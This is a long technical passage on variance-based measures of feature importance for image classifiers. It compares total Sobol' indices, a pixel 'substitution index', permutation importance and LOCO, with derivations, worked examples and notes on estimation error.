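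Their recommendation depends on the pixels being independent. Halfway through a winding-stairs sequence, the top of the image has new values and the bottom is still from the starting image. If the pixels are independent, this hybrid has the same distribution as any other image. Pixels in real photographs are not independent, so the sequence would soon be swapping pixels in hybrids that don't follow the distribution of photographs, and the average would no longer estimate the substitution index. The naive and radial designs avoid this because their originals are always real images.

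The correlations between the radial design's estimates can help when we rank pixels. If a few extreme originals inflate the estimates for two pixels together, much of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other. Suppose that two estimates each have a standard error of 0.010 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.006 for their difference and 0.019 for their sum, whereas both would be 0.014 if the errors were independent. Hoyt and Owen note that the features that make the radial design a poor choice for estimating the mean dimension make it a good one for comparing indices. A heat map compares indices, so it makes sense to use the same originals and donors for every pixel.

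### Standard errors and rare large changes

The estimated index is an average, so the usual standard error of an average applies. Merrick (2019), in *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, uses it for a related measure, the average change in the loss when a random value replaces a feature. For the index, we calculate half the squared change for each pair, find the standard deviation s of these r numbers, and divide it by the square root of r:

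standard error = s / √r.

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For the five swaps above, s is 0.036 and the standard error is 0.016, so the interval runs from −0.005 to 0.057. The interval includes negative values, which an index can't have, and this suggests that five swaps are too few.

In a radial design, the same method gives standard errors for comparisons and sums. To compare two pixels, we subtract their halved squared changes within each pair and compute the standard error of the r differences. For a sum, we add the values for all the features within each pair and compute the standard error of the r totals. Both calculations account for the correlations automatically.

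The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. The code in Hahn's thesis gives each test image the next one in the list as its donor, so neighbouring pairs share an image and the formula is only approximate. Merrick also separates two kinds of uncertainty. If the images are a sample from a larger population, the standard error should reflect both the choice of images and the choice of donors. If we only care about this particular set, only the donors are random, and we can repeat the calculation several times with new donors to see how much the results vary.

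The standard error of a normalised index needs a different formula because the index's denominator is uncertain too. Azzini and colleagues derive one for large samples. For each pair, we take the squared finite change and subtract the normalised index times the squared difference between the outputs on the original and the donor. The standard error is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by 2σ²√r, where σ² is the output variance. In their test on a function of ten inputs, the formula overstated the variance of Jansen's estimate by a factor of about two. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the points more evenly than independent draws, so the formula may be more accurate for random pairs of images.

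All these standard errors can mislead if an index depends on a few large changes. Take three pixels that all have a true index of 0.5, and use 20,000 pairs for each:

| Effect of the swap | Expected number of changes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the output by 1 every time | 20,000 | 0 |
| Changes it by 10 in 1% of cases | 200 | 0.035 |
| Changes it by 100 in 0.01% of cases | 2 | 0.35 |

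For the last two pixels, the standard error divided by the index is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of changes. With only two expected changes, the estimate is almost useless. There is also a 14% chance that none of the 20,000 swaps produces a change. The estimated index and its estimated standard error would then both be zero, so the pixel would appear irrelevant, with no sign of uncertainty.

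Classifiers can easily produce rare changes like these. For example, a pixel near the edge of the digit images might contain ink in only one image out of 10,000. A swap changes that pixel only if that image is the original or the donor, which happens about four times in 20,000 swaps. A few images on which the network is confidently wrong could also dominate an index if the output is the loss, which has no upper limit, whereas a probability can change by at most 1. It is therefore worth checking whether most of the sum of squares comes from the largest few changes. If so, the remedy is more pairs or an output with a limited range.

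With 3,072 features, we should expect about 150 of the 95% intervals to exclude the true value even if the intervals are reliable, so a single bright pixel on a heat map is less trustworthy than a bright region.

### Estimates without extra runs

Some methods, which statisticians call given-data methods, use only a fixed list of inputs and their outputs, with no swapping. Hahn and colleagues also say their procedure works from given data, but they mean only that the pixel values come from the data. They still have to run the classifier on millions of modified images.

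Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, developed such a method for models with more than 10,000 inputs. They sort the examples into bins, for instance 50, by the value of one input and compute the variance of the output within each bin. The average of these variances, weighted by the number of examples in each bin, estimates the variance that remains once we know that input. Subtracting this average from the total variance gives the first-order index. They reuse the same examples for every input, so the number of model runs doesn't grow with the number of inputs. The method processes examples in batches and stores only a few running statistics per bin, so the full data never have to fit in memory.

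Their inputs were the weights of neural networks on analog hardware. They could not set a weight to a chosen value, and small errors in programming each weight made it slightly random. One network, which classified CIFAR-10 images, had 174,128 weights. From 750,000 random versions of it, they identified 1,205 weights whose effect on accuracy could be distinguished from the noise.

The method's limitation for pixels is that it estimates only first-order indices, which miss any effect that a pixel has purely through interactions. Portone and colleagues note that given-data estimates of total indices need far more samples. This is because the total index is defined using the variance of the output among images that agree in every feature but one. A collection of photographs is unlikely to contain even two such images, but swapping a single pixel's value creates them.

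If a classifier completely ignores a pixel, swapping that pixel never changes the output, so its estimated index is exactly zero for any number of pairs. This is an advantage because noise in the estimates for unimportant inputs can add up. In a test with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, Portone and colleagues found that the positive first-order estimates added up to 4.37, although the true indices add up to only 0.35. Nearly all of the excess was noise from inputs with almost no effect. They remove most of it by discarding estimates below a threshold of four times the typical size of the noise.

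## What the estimates assume about the distribution of images

A set of random swaps always gives a number, but the meaning of that number depends on how we choose the images and on how their pixels vary together. Four assumptions matter:

| Assumption | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The originals are independent draws from the population of interest | The estimates approach that population's indices, and the usual standard errors apply |
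| Each donor is an independent draw from the same population | The replacement value follows the pixel's marginal distribution in that population |
| The output has finite variance on original and swapped images | The indices are finite |
| The pixels are independent of each other | The result equals the total index, which is then a sum of variance components |

Real pixels violate the last assumption. The other three are enough for the procedure to estimate the substitution index, τ′_j, an average that is well defined for any joint distribution of the pixels.

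### Originals and donors

The population of interest is the images that we want the result to describe. For a classifier, these are usually the images it will be used on, which the test set represents. Training images can be a poor substitute. The three networks of Hahn and colleagues made no errors on their training images but misclassified between 19% and 30% of the test images. If the output is the loss, estimates from swaps between training images would describe a network that is almost always right.

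Whether the images are independent mainly affects the standard errors. Twenty frames from the same video contain little more information than one frame, so counting them as twenty independent images makes the standard error too small.

The choice of donors affects the index itself. Suppose that half of a collection are sevens and half are ones, and that a certain pixel contains ink in 90% of the sevens and 10% of the ones. To keep things simple, let the output be 1 if the pixel contains ink and 0 if it doesn't. The index is then half the probability that the original and the donor differ at that pixel:

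| Originals | Donors | Probability that they differ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | All images | 50% | 0.25 |
| Sevens | Sevens | 18% | 0.09 |
| Sevens | Ones | 82% | 0.41 |

Swaps among the sevens show only how the pixel varies within one digit, so they miss the difference between ones and sevens, which is the main reason a classifier would use this pixel. Swaps from ones into sevens exaggerate that difference. The total index of a 0/1 output never exceeds ¼, so 0.41 cannot be a total index.

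We can easily restrict the donors by accident. The code in Hahn's thesis uses the next image in the list as the donor, which works only if the list is in random order. In a list sorted by class, nearly every donor would have the same class as its original, and the index of this pixel would fall from 0.25 to about 0.09. If we record the classes of each pair, we can also calculate a separate index for each combination of classes without extra runs. With ten equally common classes, however, 20,000 pairs include only about 200 for each combination.

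Two papers on sensitivity analysis study this dependence on the population in general. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) treats the total index as a function of the probability distribution and examines how much the index changes when the distribution changes slightly. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) calculates the derivative of the index with respect to the marginal distributions of independent inputs. For image classifiers, a simpler check is to repeat the swaps on a second collection of images.

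The assumption of finite variance usually holds for classifiers. Pixel values have a limited range and the logits of a standard network vary continuously with them, so the logits, the probabilities and the loss are all bounded. In practice, the loss can still become infinite if the computer rounds the probability of the true class down to 0, so it is safer to compute the loss directly from the logits.

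When the inputs are unbounded, an output with finite variance on real data can have infinite variance after a swap. Let x and z be standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, and let the output be exp((x − z)²/2). Its variance is finite on real pairs because x and z are rarely far apart. Swapping x often moves them apart, which makes the variance infinite.

### Independence between pixels

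For a single pixel, Jansen's identity requires only that the pixel is independent of all the others jointly. The others may be correlated among themselves. For the identity to hold for every pixel, all the pixels have to be mutually independent. Swapping a pixel's red, green and blue values together removes the problem of correlations between the three colours, but not between neighbouring pixels.

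The variance decomposition fails when the inputs are dependent, because the parts of the function are no longer orthogonal. Take the output x + z, where x and z again have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The output's variance is 3.8, of which 2 comes from the separate variances of x and z and 1.8 comes from their covariance. The covariance cannot be attributed to x or z alone, and it is not an interaction, because the function is a sum.

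*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) defines the total index for any distribution of the inputs, but splits the variance into components only when the inputs are independent. Hahn and colleagues also note that, with correlated features, the total index still measures a reduction in variance but is no longer linked to interactions. To measure interactions, they swap uncorrelated combinations of pixels instead of the pixels themselves.

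### Three indices for correlated pixels

Once pixels are correlated, there are three quantities that a swap might measure. Each one fixes the other features at their values r in a real image, draws two values of x_j, and takes half the expected squared difference between the two outputs. They differ in how they draw the two values:

| Index | First value of x_j | Second value of x_j | How often each is bright |
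|---|---|---|---|
| Total index, τ_j | Conditional | Conditional | 75% and 75% |
| Substitution index, τ′_j | Conditional | Marginal | 75% and 40% |
| Decorrelated index, ψ_j | Marginal | Marginal | 40% and 40% |

The last column shows the two values of pixel A when pixel B is bright, for the earlier collection of 100 images. In that collection, A is bright in 40% of all images but in 75% of those where B is bright. For the substitution index, the first value of A comes from the real image and the second from the donor image.

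The decorrelated index is the total index that the function would have if x_j were independent of the other features and nothing else changed, so the other features would keep their correlations with each other. Hoyt and Owen instead computed indices with all 784 pixels made independent. For example, if the output is the product of three standard normal features, x, y and z, where y and z are always equal, the decorrelated index of x is the average of y⁴, which is 3. If all three features were independent, the index of x would be 1.

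*An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) shows that, even when features are correlated, the total index τ_j is still the smallest mean squared error with which any function of the other features can approximate the output. In photographs, we can often estimate a pixel's value well from a neighbouring pixel, so we should expect total indices to be small, even for pixels that the classifier relies on.

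In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) list several other expressions for the same index. One is the rise in the squared error of the best possible predictor when it loses access to the feature. Another is half the rise in error when a value drawn from the feature's conditional distribution replaces it. They argue that retraining a model and perturbing its inputs, which the literature often treats as rival approaches, can therefore estimate the same quantity. One expression on their list, the average variance of the target given the other features, agrees with the rest only if the features determine the target completely. Otherwise it also includes the variance of the noise. Pixels determine a classifier's output completely, so this expression agrees with the others here.

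Whether a small total index is a fault depends on the question. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) counts it as a serious flaw that the index "substantially underestimates the importance" of a highly correlated feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that this is not always a flaw. In their example of predicting house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area contain overlapping information, so both should score lower if the goal is to find out what each one adds. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) similarly recommends conditional measures for selecting features, deciding which data to acquire, and compression.

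The total index seems the wrong choice for a map of what a classifier responds to. It would give a low score to a pixel with a large effect on the output just because the pixel resembles its neighbours. It is also harder to estimate because it requires draws from the conditional distribution.

### How the three indices are related

The substitution index combines the other two indices with a third term. Its derivation follows the proof of Jansen's identity, but without assuming that the original pixel value and the donor's value have the same distribution.

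Fix the other features at r. As before, let A be the output on the original image and B the output after the swap. Write C(r) for the mean of A, which averages the output over the conditional distribution of x_j. Write M(r) for the mean of B, which averages the output over the marginal distribution. With r fixed, A and B are independent, so

E[(A − B)² | r] = Var(A | r) + Var(B | r) + (M(r) − C(r))².

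Now average over r. The first term on the right becomes the total index and the second becomes the decorrelated index. The left-hand side becomes twice the substitution index:

2τ′_j = τ_j + ψ_j + E[(M(r) − C(r))²].

The last term measures how far the swap shifts the average output for given values of the other features. If x_j is independent of the other features, this shift is zero and the two variances are equal, so all three indices agree.

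Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, had already found these three terms for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Permutation importance, a common measure of a feature's importance in a forest, is the rise in prediction error after shuffling the feature's values among the examples. Bénard and colleagues proved that, as the training set grows, the rise in squared error approaches the sum of the same three terms. They call the decorrelated index the "marginal total Sobol index". They write that the shift term "seems to have no clear interpretation" because it mixes the shape of the function with the dependence between the features.

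Their theorem requires the forest to converge to the true relationship between the features and the target. The identity above is only algebra, so it holds for any function with finite variance, including a badly trained classifier.

Bénard and colleagues also found that software packages use the name "permutation importance" for different quantities. Two of the three common versions approach twice the substitution index. The third shuffles the feature separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before calculating the error. In a large forest, this compares the real prediction with an average over many donors, so the variation between donors cancels and ψ_j drops out of the sum.

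We can use the same idea to separate part of the substitution index for a classifier. We take two donors for each original and let B_1 and B_2 be the outputs after swapping in each donor's value. Half the average of (B_1 − B_2)² estimates ψ_j, because both values of x_j now come from the marginal distribution. The average of (A − B_1)(A − B_2) estimates the sum of τ_j and the shift term. This takes twice as many runs on modified images. We would need to know the conditional distribution to separate τ_j from the shift term.

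### Two worked cases

If x and z are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, then x has mean 0.9z and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for a given z. The marginal distribution of x has mean 0 and variance 1.

First let the output be x + z. With z fixed, the variance of the output equals the variance of x, so τ = 0.19 and ψ = 1. The average output is z under the marginal distribution and 1.9z under the conditional one. The shift is 0.9z, and its average square is 0.81. Adding τ, ψ and 0.81 gives 2, so τ′ = 1.

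Now let the output be xz. With z fixed, the variance of the output is z² times the variance of x. The average of z² is 1, so τ and ψ are again 0.19 and 1. For the same fixed z, the average output is 0 under the marginal distribution and 0.9z² under the conditional one. The average of z⁴ is 3, so the shift term is 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. The three terms add up to 3.62, so τ′ = 1.81.

| Output | τ | ψ | Shift term | τ′ |
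|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + z | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| xz | 0.19 | 1 | 2.43 | 1.81 |

With no correlation, every index in the table would be 1. With correlation ρ, the total index of x falls to 1 − ρ² for both the sum and the product. Its substitution index stays at 1 for the sum and rises to 1 + ρ² for the product.

The product behaves this way because its sign depends on whether x and z have the same sign. In real pairs they usually do, so the output is usually positive. A swap removes this correlation, and the output becomes negative about half the time. Classifiers may well contain similar interactions, since neighbouring pixels in a continuous stroke or edge have similar values. If so, the substitution index would give those pixels a higher score than if they varied independently.

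Correlation can also push a normalised substitution index above 1, which is the maximum for a normalised total index. If x and z have a correlation of −0.9, they nearly cancel in the sum x + z, so the variance of the output is only 0.2. The substitution index of x is still 1, so its normalised value is 5.

When a function has interactions, conditional replacement can produce larger changes than marginal replacement, and ψ_j can be smaller than τ_j. Borgonovo and colleagues argue that conditional replacement must produce smaller changes because it keeps the new value closer to the original. Bénard and colleagues prove that ψ_j is at least as large as τ_j for additive functions, and suggest that this may also be true with interactions.

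Suppose pixel B is bright in 20 of 100 images. Pixel A is bright in 8 of those 20 and in 2 of the other 80, so it is bright in 10% of all images. Let the output be 1 if both pixels are bright and 0 otherwise. Swapping A can then change the output only when B is bright. The conditional variance of A in those images is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, while its marginal variance across all images is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A therefore has a total index of 0.048, a substitution index of 0.042 and a decorrelated index of 0.018.

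Conditional replacement produces larger changes here because A varies more when B is bright than across the whole collection. Pixels near the edge of a digit could easily behave like this, because they are almost always dark and their value is uncertain only when a neighbouring pixel contains ink.

### Is the substitution index the decorrelated index?

Borgonovo and colleagues identify τ′_j with an index by Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman, and conclude that permutation importance equals twice that index when the model predicts perfectly and the error is squared. In the worked cases, this is true for the sum but not for the product.

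In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) start from LOCO ("leave out covariates"), the loss of accuracy when we drop a feature from a regression. For a perfect predictor, LOCO equals the total index. They propose a version that correlation does not affect. They replace the joint distribution with one in which the feature is independent of the other features, then calculate LOCO under the new distribution, which gives ψ_j. In the formula of Borgonovo and colleagues, the original image comes from the real joint distribution and only the replacement value is independent, so the result is τ′_j.

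*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023), which Borgonovo and colleagues cite, uses a slightly different definition that divides the decorrelated index by the variance of the feature. In a linear model, the index then equals the square of the feature's coefficient. With this definition, the two indices differ even for additive functions, unless the feature has a variance of 1.

Borgonovo and colleagues' main test function illustrates both points. It is a weighted sum of ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the first two have a correlation of 0 in one experiment and 0.9 in another. The first feature has a weight of 1 and a variance of 1/12, so its substitution index and its 2021 decorrelated index are both 1/12, or about 0.083, whatever the correlation. Its 2023 decorrelated index is 1. Because the function is additive, these experiments could not show that τ′_j and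 ψ_j differ in general.

In the same experiment, Borgonovo and colleagues use twice the total index as the ground truth for permutation importance. For the first feature, this ground truth falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises to 0.9. They report that ordinary permutation importance instead stays close to its value under independence for both the linear model and the neural network. This is expected, because shuffling estimates twice the substitution index, which is 0.167 with or without the correlation. For these two models, the gap mostly reflects a difference between two definitions rather than an error in the estimates. That difference does not explain the result for the random forest, where permutation importance rose when the features became correlated.

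We can prove that τ′_j = ψ_j whenever the output is a function of x_j plus a function of the other features, however those other features interact with each other. In that case, the total index is the part of the variance of x_j's contribution that remains when we know the other features, and the shift term is the part that the other features explain. The two parts add up to the variance of the contribution, which is ψ_j, so the right-hand side of the identity is 2ψ_j.

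Interactions between x_j and the rest can raise or lower the substitution index. The product xz raises it to 1.81 times the decorrelated index. It is always at least half the decorrelated index, because the other two terms in the identity are not negative. The same product reaches that limit when x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and z is 1 when x is 0 and 0 otherwise. The output is then 0 for every real pair, and the other two terms are zero. The decorrelated index ψ is 2/9, and the substitution index τ′ is 1/9.

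The two indices can rank features differently. If the output is xz + 1.2w, where w is an independent standard normal feature, both indices are 1.44 for w. The decorrelated index for x is 1, which ranks x below w, but the substitution index for x is 1.81, which ranks x above w.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) also present as a separate index one based on half the squared difference between the outputs for two independent values of the feature. By Jansen's identity, this is the same as their decorrelated index. The procedure with two donors estimates the same quantity, apart from the division by the feature's variance.

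### What an index of zero means

Hahn and colleagues state that τ′_j is zero if and only if the output is independent of the feature, even when the features are correlated. They credit this to a manuscript that was then unpublished. If "independent" has its usual statistical meaning, the claim fails in both directions:

| Features | Output | Does x_1 tell us anything about the output? | τ′_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
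| Two identical pixels | x_2 | Yes, everything | 0 |
| Two identical pixels | x_1 − x_2 | No, the output is always 0 | The variance of x_1 |
| Two independent fair coins | "Exclusive or" | No | ¼ |

In the first row, the classifier uses only the second pixel, so swapping the first never changes the output. But the two pixels are identical, so the first pixel's value is enough to predict the output exactly. The second row uses the function from the earlier example by Ewald and colleagues. Its output is 0 for every real image, but swapping the first pixel can make the output nonzero. In the last row, the claim fails even though the features are independent.

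The claim is correct if "independent" means the function does not use the feature. Borgonovo and colleagues word it that way and credit the result to Verdinelli and Wasserman. The 2023 paper requires a good importance measure to be zero exactly when the regression function does not use the feature. However, it says the decorrelated index meets this requirement, and doesn't mention the substitution index.

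The result also holds for pixels. If τ′_j is zero, ψ_j must be zero too, because the terms of the identity cannot be negative. Conversely, if ψ_j is zero, all the values that donors can supply give the same output for a given background. A digital image has a limited number of brightness levels, so the original image's value is among those that donors can supply. Therefore no swap can change the output, and τ′_j is zero.

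The total index does not have this property. If two pixels always have the same value and the output is x_1, then τ_1 is zero, because the second pixel determines the first. Bénard and colleagues prove that τ_j and ψ_j are zero in the same cases, but they assume that every combination of feature values can occur. That assumption rules out identical pixels, along with most other regularities of real images.

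Identical features occur in practice. When someone saves a grey photograph in a colour format, its red, green and blue values are equal at every pixel. On a collection of such photographs, a classifier would give the same outputs whether it used only the red value, only the green value or the average of the two. But the substitution index of the red value would be v, 0 or v/4 respectively, where v is the variance of the red value.

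Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that, in regression, the importance of a feature that is perfectly correlated with the others cannot be identified from the data. If the red and green values are equal in every image in the collection, we can still calculate the index for a trained classifier, because we can run the network on an image where they differ. But the index then depends entirely on images that never occur in the collection.

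Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. They also consider conditional independence, which lies between the other two notions of independence. A feature is conditionally independent of the target if it adds no information about the target once we know all the other features. They argue that, under standard assumptions about the noise, this holds exactly when the best predictor doesn't use the feature. They conclude that permutation importance detects conditional dependence, although many authors consider it suitable only for detecting marginal association.

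This conclusion concerns the best predictor and may not apply to a particular network. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in real images never differ by more than half the brightness scale, although neither determines the other. A network returns 1 if they differ by at most that much and 0 otherwise. Its output is 1 for every real image, so neither pixel adds any information about the output. But a swap can move the pixels further apart, so both have a positive substitution index.

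For trained models, Reyero Lobo and colleagues also assume that a model's response to uninformative features fades as the amount of training data grows. Without that assumption, a positive substitution index shows that swapping the pixel can change the network's output, but not that the pixel contains any information about the image's class.

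## Changes in the prediction versus changes in the error

Permutation importance uses the same swap as the substitution index, but it measures how much the model's error rises, so it requires the correct answer for every example. The two measures agree, up to a factor of two, when a model has learned its target as well as the features allow. Otherwise they can disagree completely, because a model's predictions can depend strongly on a feature that doesn't improve its accuracy.

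### Permutation importance and its variants

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in *Random Forests* (2001). Each tree in a forest learns from a random sample of the examples, which leaves some examples over. Breiman runs these left-out examples through the tree, shuffles one feature's values among them, runs them again, and records the rise in error. The feature's importance is the average rise over all the trees. For squared error, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, write the quantity that this procedure estimates as

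PI_j = E[(Y − g(x′_j, r))²] − E[(Y − g(x_j, r))²].

Here Y is the target, meaning the correct answer for the original example, and g is the model's prediction. The formula is not specific to trees.

Instead of shuffling, Merrick randomly draws one or more replacement values from the dataset for each example. We can calculate a confidence interval as for the substitution index, but permutation importance can be negative, so an interval that extends below zero is not a sign of too few swaps. The first line of Merrick's formula for the estimate subtracts the two losses in the wrong order.

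The interval applies to one trained model and doesn't account for the randomness of training. Testing whether a feature matters to the best possible predictor is harder. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that an ordinary t-test on permutation importance produces too many false positives, particularly when features are highly correlated, and they know of no fully valid test.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) averages the loss over every pair of different examples, taking the feature from one and everything else, including the correct answer, from the other. Pairing an example with itself would bias the result. A random shuffle has this bias because, on average, it gives one example its own value back. With n examples, this multiplies the expected rise in error by (n − 1)/n, which makes a negligible difference for 10,000 images. The paper also gives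 a version that needs less computation, which divides the data into two halves and exchanges the feature's values between them.

They mainly report the ratio of the error after the swap to the error before it, instead of the difference. A ratio of 1 means the swap doesn't change the average error, and a ratio of 2 means the swap doubles it. The ratio depends heavily on the model's initial error. If a swap raises the squared error by 0.167, the ratio is about 18 for a model with an initial error of 0.01 but only 2.4 for one with an initial error of 0.12.

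The names are not settled. *LUCID* (2026) uses "permutation feature importance" for the average discrepancy between the predictions before and after the swap, which doesn't involve the correct answers. If the discrepancy is the squared difference, this average would be twice the substitution index.

### When the rise in error is twice the substitution index

Let e = Y − g(x_j, r) be the model's error before the swap. The swap changes the prediction by φ_j, so the error afterwards is e − φ_j. Its square is

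(e − φ_j)² = e² + φ_j² − 2eφ_j.

Subtracting the original squared error and averaging gives

PI_j = E[φ_j²] − 2E[eφ_j] = 2τ′_j − 2E[eφ_j].

The cross term, E[eφ_j], is positive when swaps tend to move predictions towards the correct answer, for example by raising a prediction that was too low. A positive cross term reduces the permutation importance but does not affect the substitution index.

The cross term vanishes if the model equals the conditional mean of the target, which is the average of Y among all examples with the same feature values. The original example's features and the donor's value determine φ_j. If we hold these fixed, the target may still vary, but its average equals the prediction, so e averages to zero and so does eφ_j. Hence PI_j = 2τ′_j.

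Gregorutti and colleagues use this argument in a proof about additive models, but they need additivity only for the next step, which shows that the importance is twice the variance of the feature's own contribution.

Borgonovo and colleagues state the identity for a "perfect predictor". Taken literally, this is a much stricter condition, because a model that never makes an error has e = 0 for every example. No model can achieve this if the target contains noise. The noise in their test function has a variance of 0.01, so even the true function has a mean squared error of 0.01. Their linear model and neural network both have errors of about this size, so both must be close to the conditional mean. That is enough for the identity to hold approximately, even though neither model is a perfect predictor.

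We can also bound the gap for an imperfect model. Let b be the difference between the conditional mean and the prediction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, permutation importance differs from 2τ′_j by at most

2√(E[b²] × 2τ′_j).

For example, if 2τ′_j is 0.167 and the average of b² is 0.0001, the two measures differ by at most 0.008, or about 5%. If the average of b² is 0.01, the bound is ten times as large, so they could differ by as much as half.

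### A feature that the model should ignore

Suppose that the target is x_1, but the model has learned x_1 + 0.5x_2, where x_2 is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let x_2 be +1 or −1 with equal probability:

| Original x_2 | Donor x_2 | Change in prediction | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
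| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The squared changes average 0.5, so the substitution index is 0.25. The squared error is the same before and after every swap, so the permutation importance is 0. The swap replaces one noise value with another, which changes the prediction but doesn't make it worse.

The same calculation works for other weights. Suppose that an independent feature with variance 1 has weight β in the target and α in the model, and that the model has learned everything else exactly. The substitution index is then α² and the permutation importance is 2αβ:

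| What the model has learned | Weight in target, β | Weight in model, α | Substitution index | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A weight for pure noise | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The wrong sign | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The substitution index is the same in the first three rows because the model treats the feature in the same way. In the third row, swapping reduces the error from 1 to 0.5 because a random value causes less error than a real value with the wrong sign. Fisher and colleagues also describe this case and note that a model with a ratio below 1 is usually not the best available.

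The substitution index measures how much the model's output responds to a feature, while permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on it. The refused loan applicant in the earlier example would therefore want the substitution index. Someone deciding whether to keep collecting x_2 would learn more from permutation importance, since a value of 0 suggests that x_2 adds nothing to the model's accuracy.

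### Classifiers

For a classifier, the difference between the two measures depends on how we define the error.

If the error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, permutation importance is the loss of accuracy. Suppose swapping a pixel makes a right label wrong in 3% of cases and a wrong label right in 2%. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, so the permutation importance is 0.01. If the output is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, the substitution index is half the sum of the two percentages, rather than their difference, which gives 0.025.

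The identity with 2τ′_j also holds if the output is the probability of one class, say "7", and the target is 1 for images of a 7 and 0 for all others. The conditional mean is then the true probability that an image with these pixels is a 7. But it is clear what most photographs show, so the true probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A network that misclassifies a fifth of its test images must often output probabilities far from the true ones, so the cross term may be large.

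With cross-entropy, permutation importance is the average change in the loss, without squaring. If the network's probabilities are the true ones, this average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the probabilities before the swap to those after it, averaged over swaps. This is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is never negative. If a swap changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the expected rise in loss is

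0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.09.

The rise in error is therefore again a measure of how far the prediction moved, provided that the prediction was right to begin with.

Hahn and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their output is the loss on the original image's true label, so each finite change is a change in error, as in permutation importance, but they square the changes before averaging, as in the substitution index. Suppose that each of four swaps of one pixel raises the loss by 0.2, while four swaps of another pixel change it by +0.4, −0.4, +0.4 and −0.4. The first pixel has a permutation importance of 0.2 and an index of 0.02. The second has a permutation importance of 0 and an index of 0.08, so the two measures rank the pixels in opposite orders. Reporting the average change alongside the index would require no more runs of the network, and would show whether a pixel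 that is bright on the heat map improves the network's prediction or only changes it.

Using the loss also changes the theory, because the output now depends on the label as well as the pixels. The swap leaves the label unchanged, so the label counts as one of the "other features". Jansen's identity then requires the pixel to be independent of the other pixels and the label jointly. But such a pixel contains no information about the class, even in combination with the others, and an ideal classifier would ignore it. For any informative pixel, the index that Hahn and colleagues compute is therefore not guaranteed to equal the total index, even if all the pixels are independent of each other.

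### Retraining without the feature

A third option is LOCO (leave one covariate out), where we remove the feature, train a new model on the remaining ones, and measure how much the error rises.

For squared error, LOCO estimates the total index of the best predictor. To see why, let h be the conditional mean of the target given all the features, which is the best possible prediction. Without x_j, the best prediction is C(r), the average of h among examples with the same values of the other features. Then

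(Y − C)² = (Y − h)² + (h − C)² + 2(Y − h)(h − C).

The last term averages to zero because Y − h averages to zero for any fixed values of the features. The rise in error is therefore E[(h − C)²], the total index of h. There is no factor of two because LOCO replaces the feature's effect with an average, not with a random draw.

According to Reyero Lobo and colleagues, the same comparison with cross-entropy gives the conditional mutual information between the feature and the class, which is how much the feature reduces our uncertainty about the class once we know the other features. Du and colleagues warn that retraining may not give the same result as replacing the feature with a conditional draw for losses other than squared error.

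Some software defines the total index by retraining. HiDimStat's *Total Sobol Index*, a documentation page for a feature importance library, does this for both squared error and cross-entropy. Its formula subtracts the retrained model's error from the full model's, so useful features would get negative scores.

LOCO estimates a property of the best predictor, which may differ from the model we have. In the noise example, the best predictor is x_1, so the total index of x_2 is 0. The trained model has an error of 0.25, and a new model without x_2 could predict the target exactly. The measured LOCO is then −0.25, which is correctly negative because removing the feature would help. For the same feature and model, the substitution index is 0.25 and the permutation importance is 0.

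The measures also differ when many features contain the same information, as neighbouring pixels do. Gregorutti and colleagues calculate the permutation importance of equally correlated, normally distributed features in the best linear model. In the table below, all features and the target have variance 1, each feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the target, and the features have correlations of 0.9 with each other. The LOCO values follow from the same model:

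| Number of features | Weight of each | Permutation importance of each | LOCO of each | Permutation importance of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.019 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.011 | 0.0006 | 0.79 |

Gregorutti and colleagues say permutation importance falls because the other features carry similar information, so shuffling one raises the error less. This is only indirectly true. The model stays fixed during the shuffle, so it cannot rely more on the other features to compensate. The importance falls because training has already divided the weight among these features. LOCO importance falls much further because LOCO retrains the model without the feature, so the missing feature's weight can shift to the rest.

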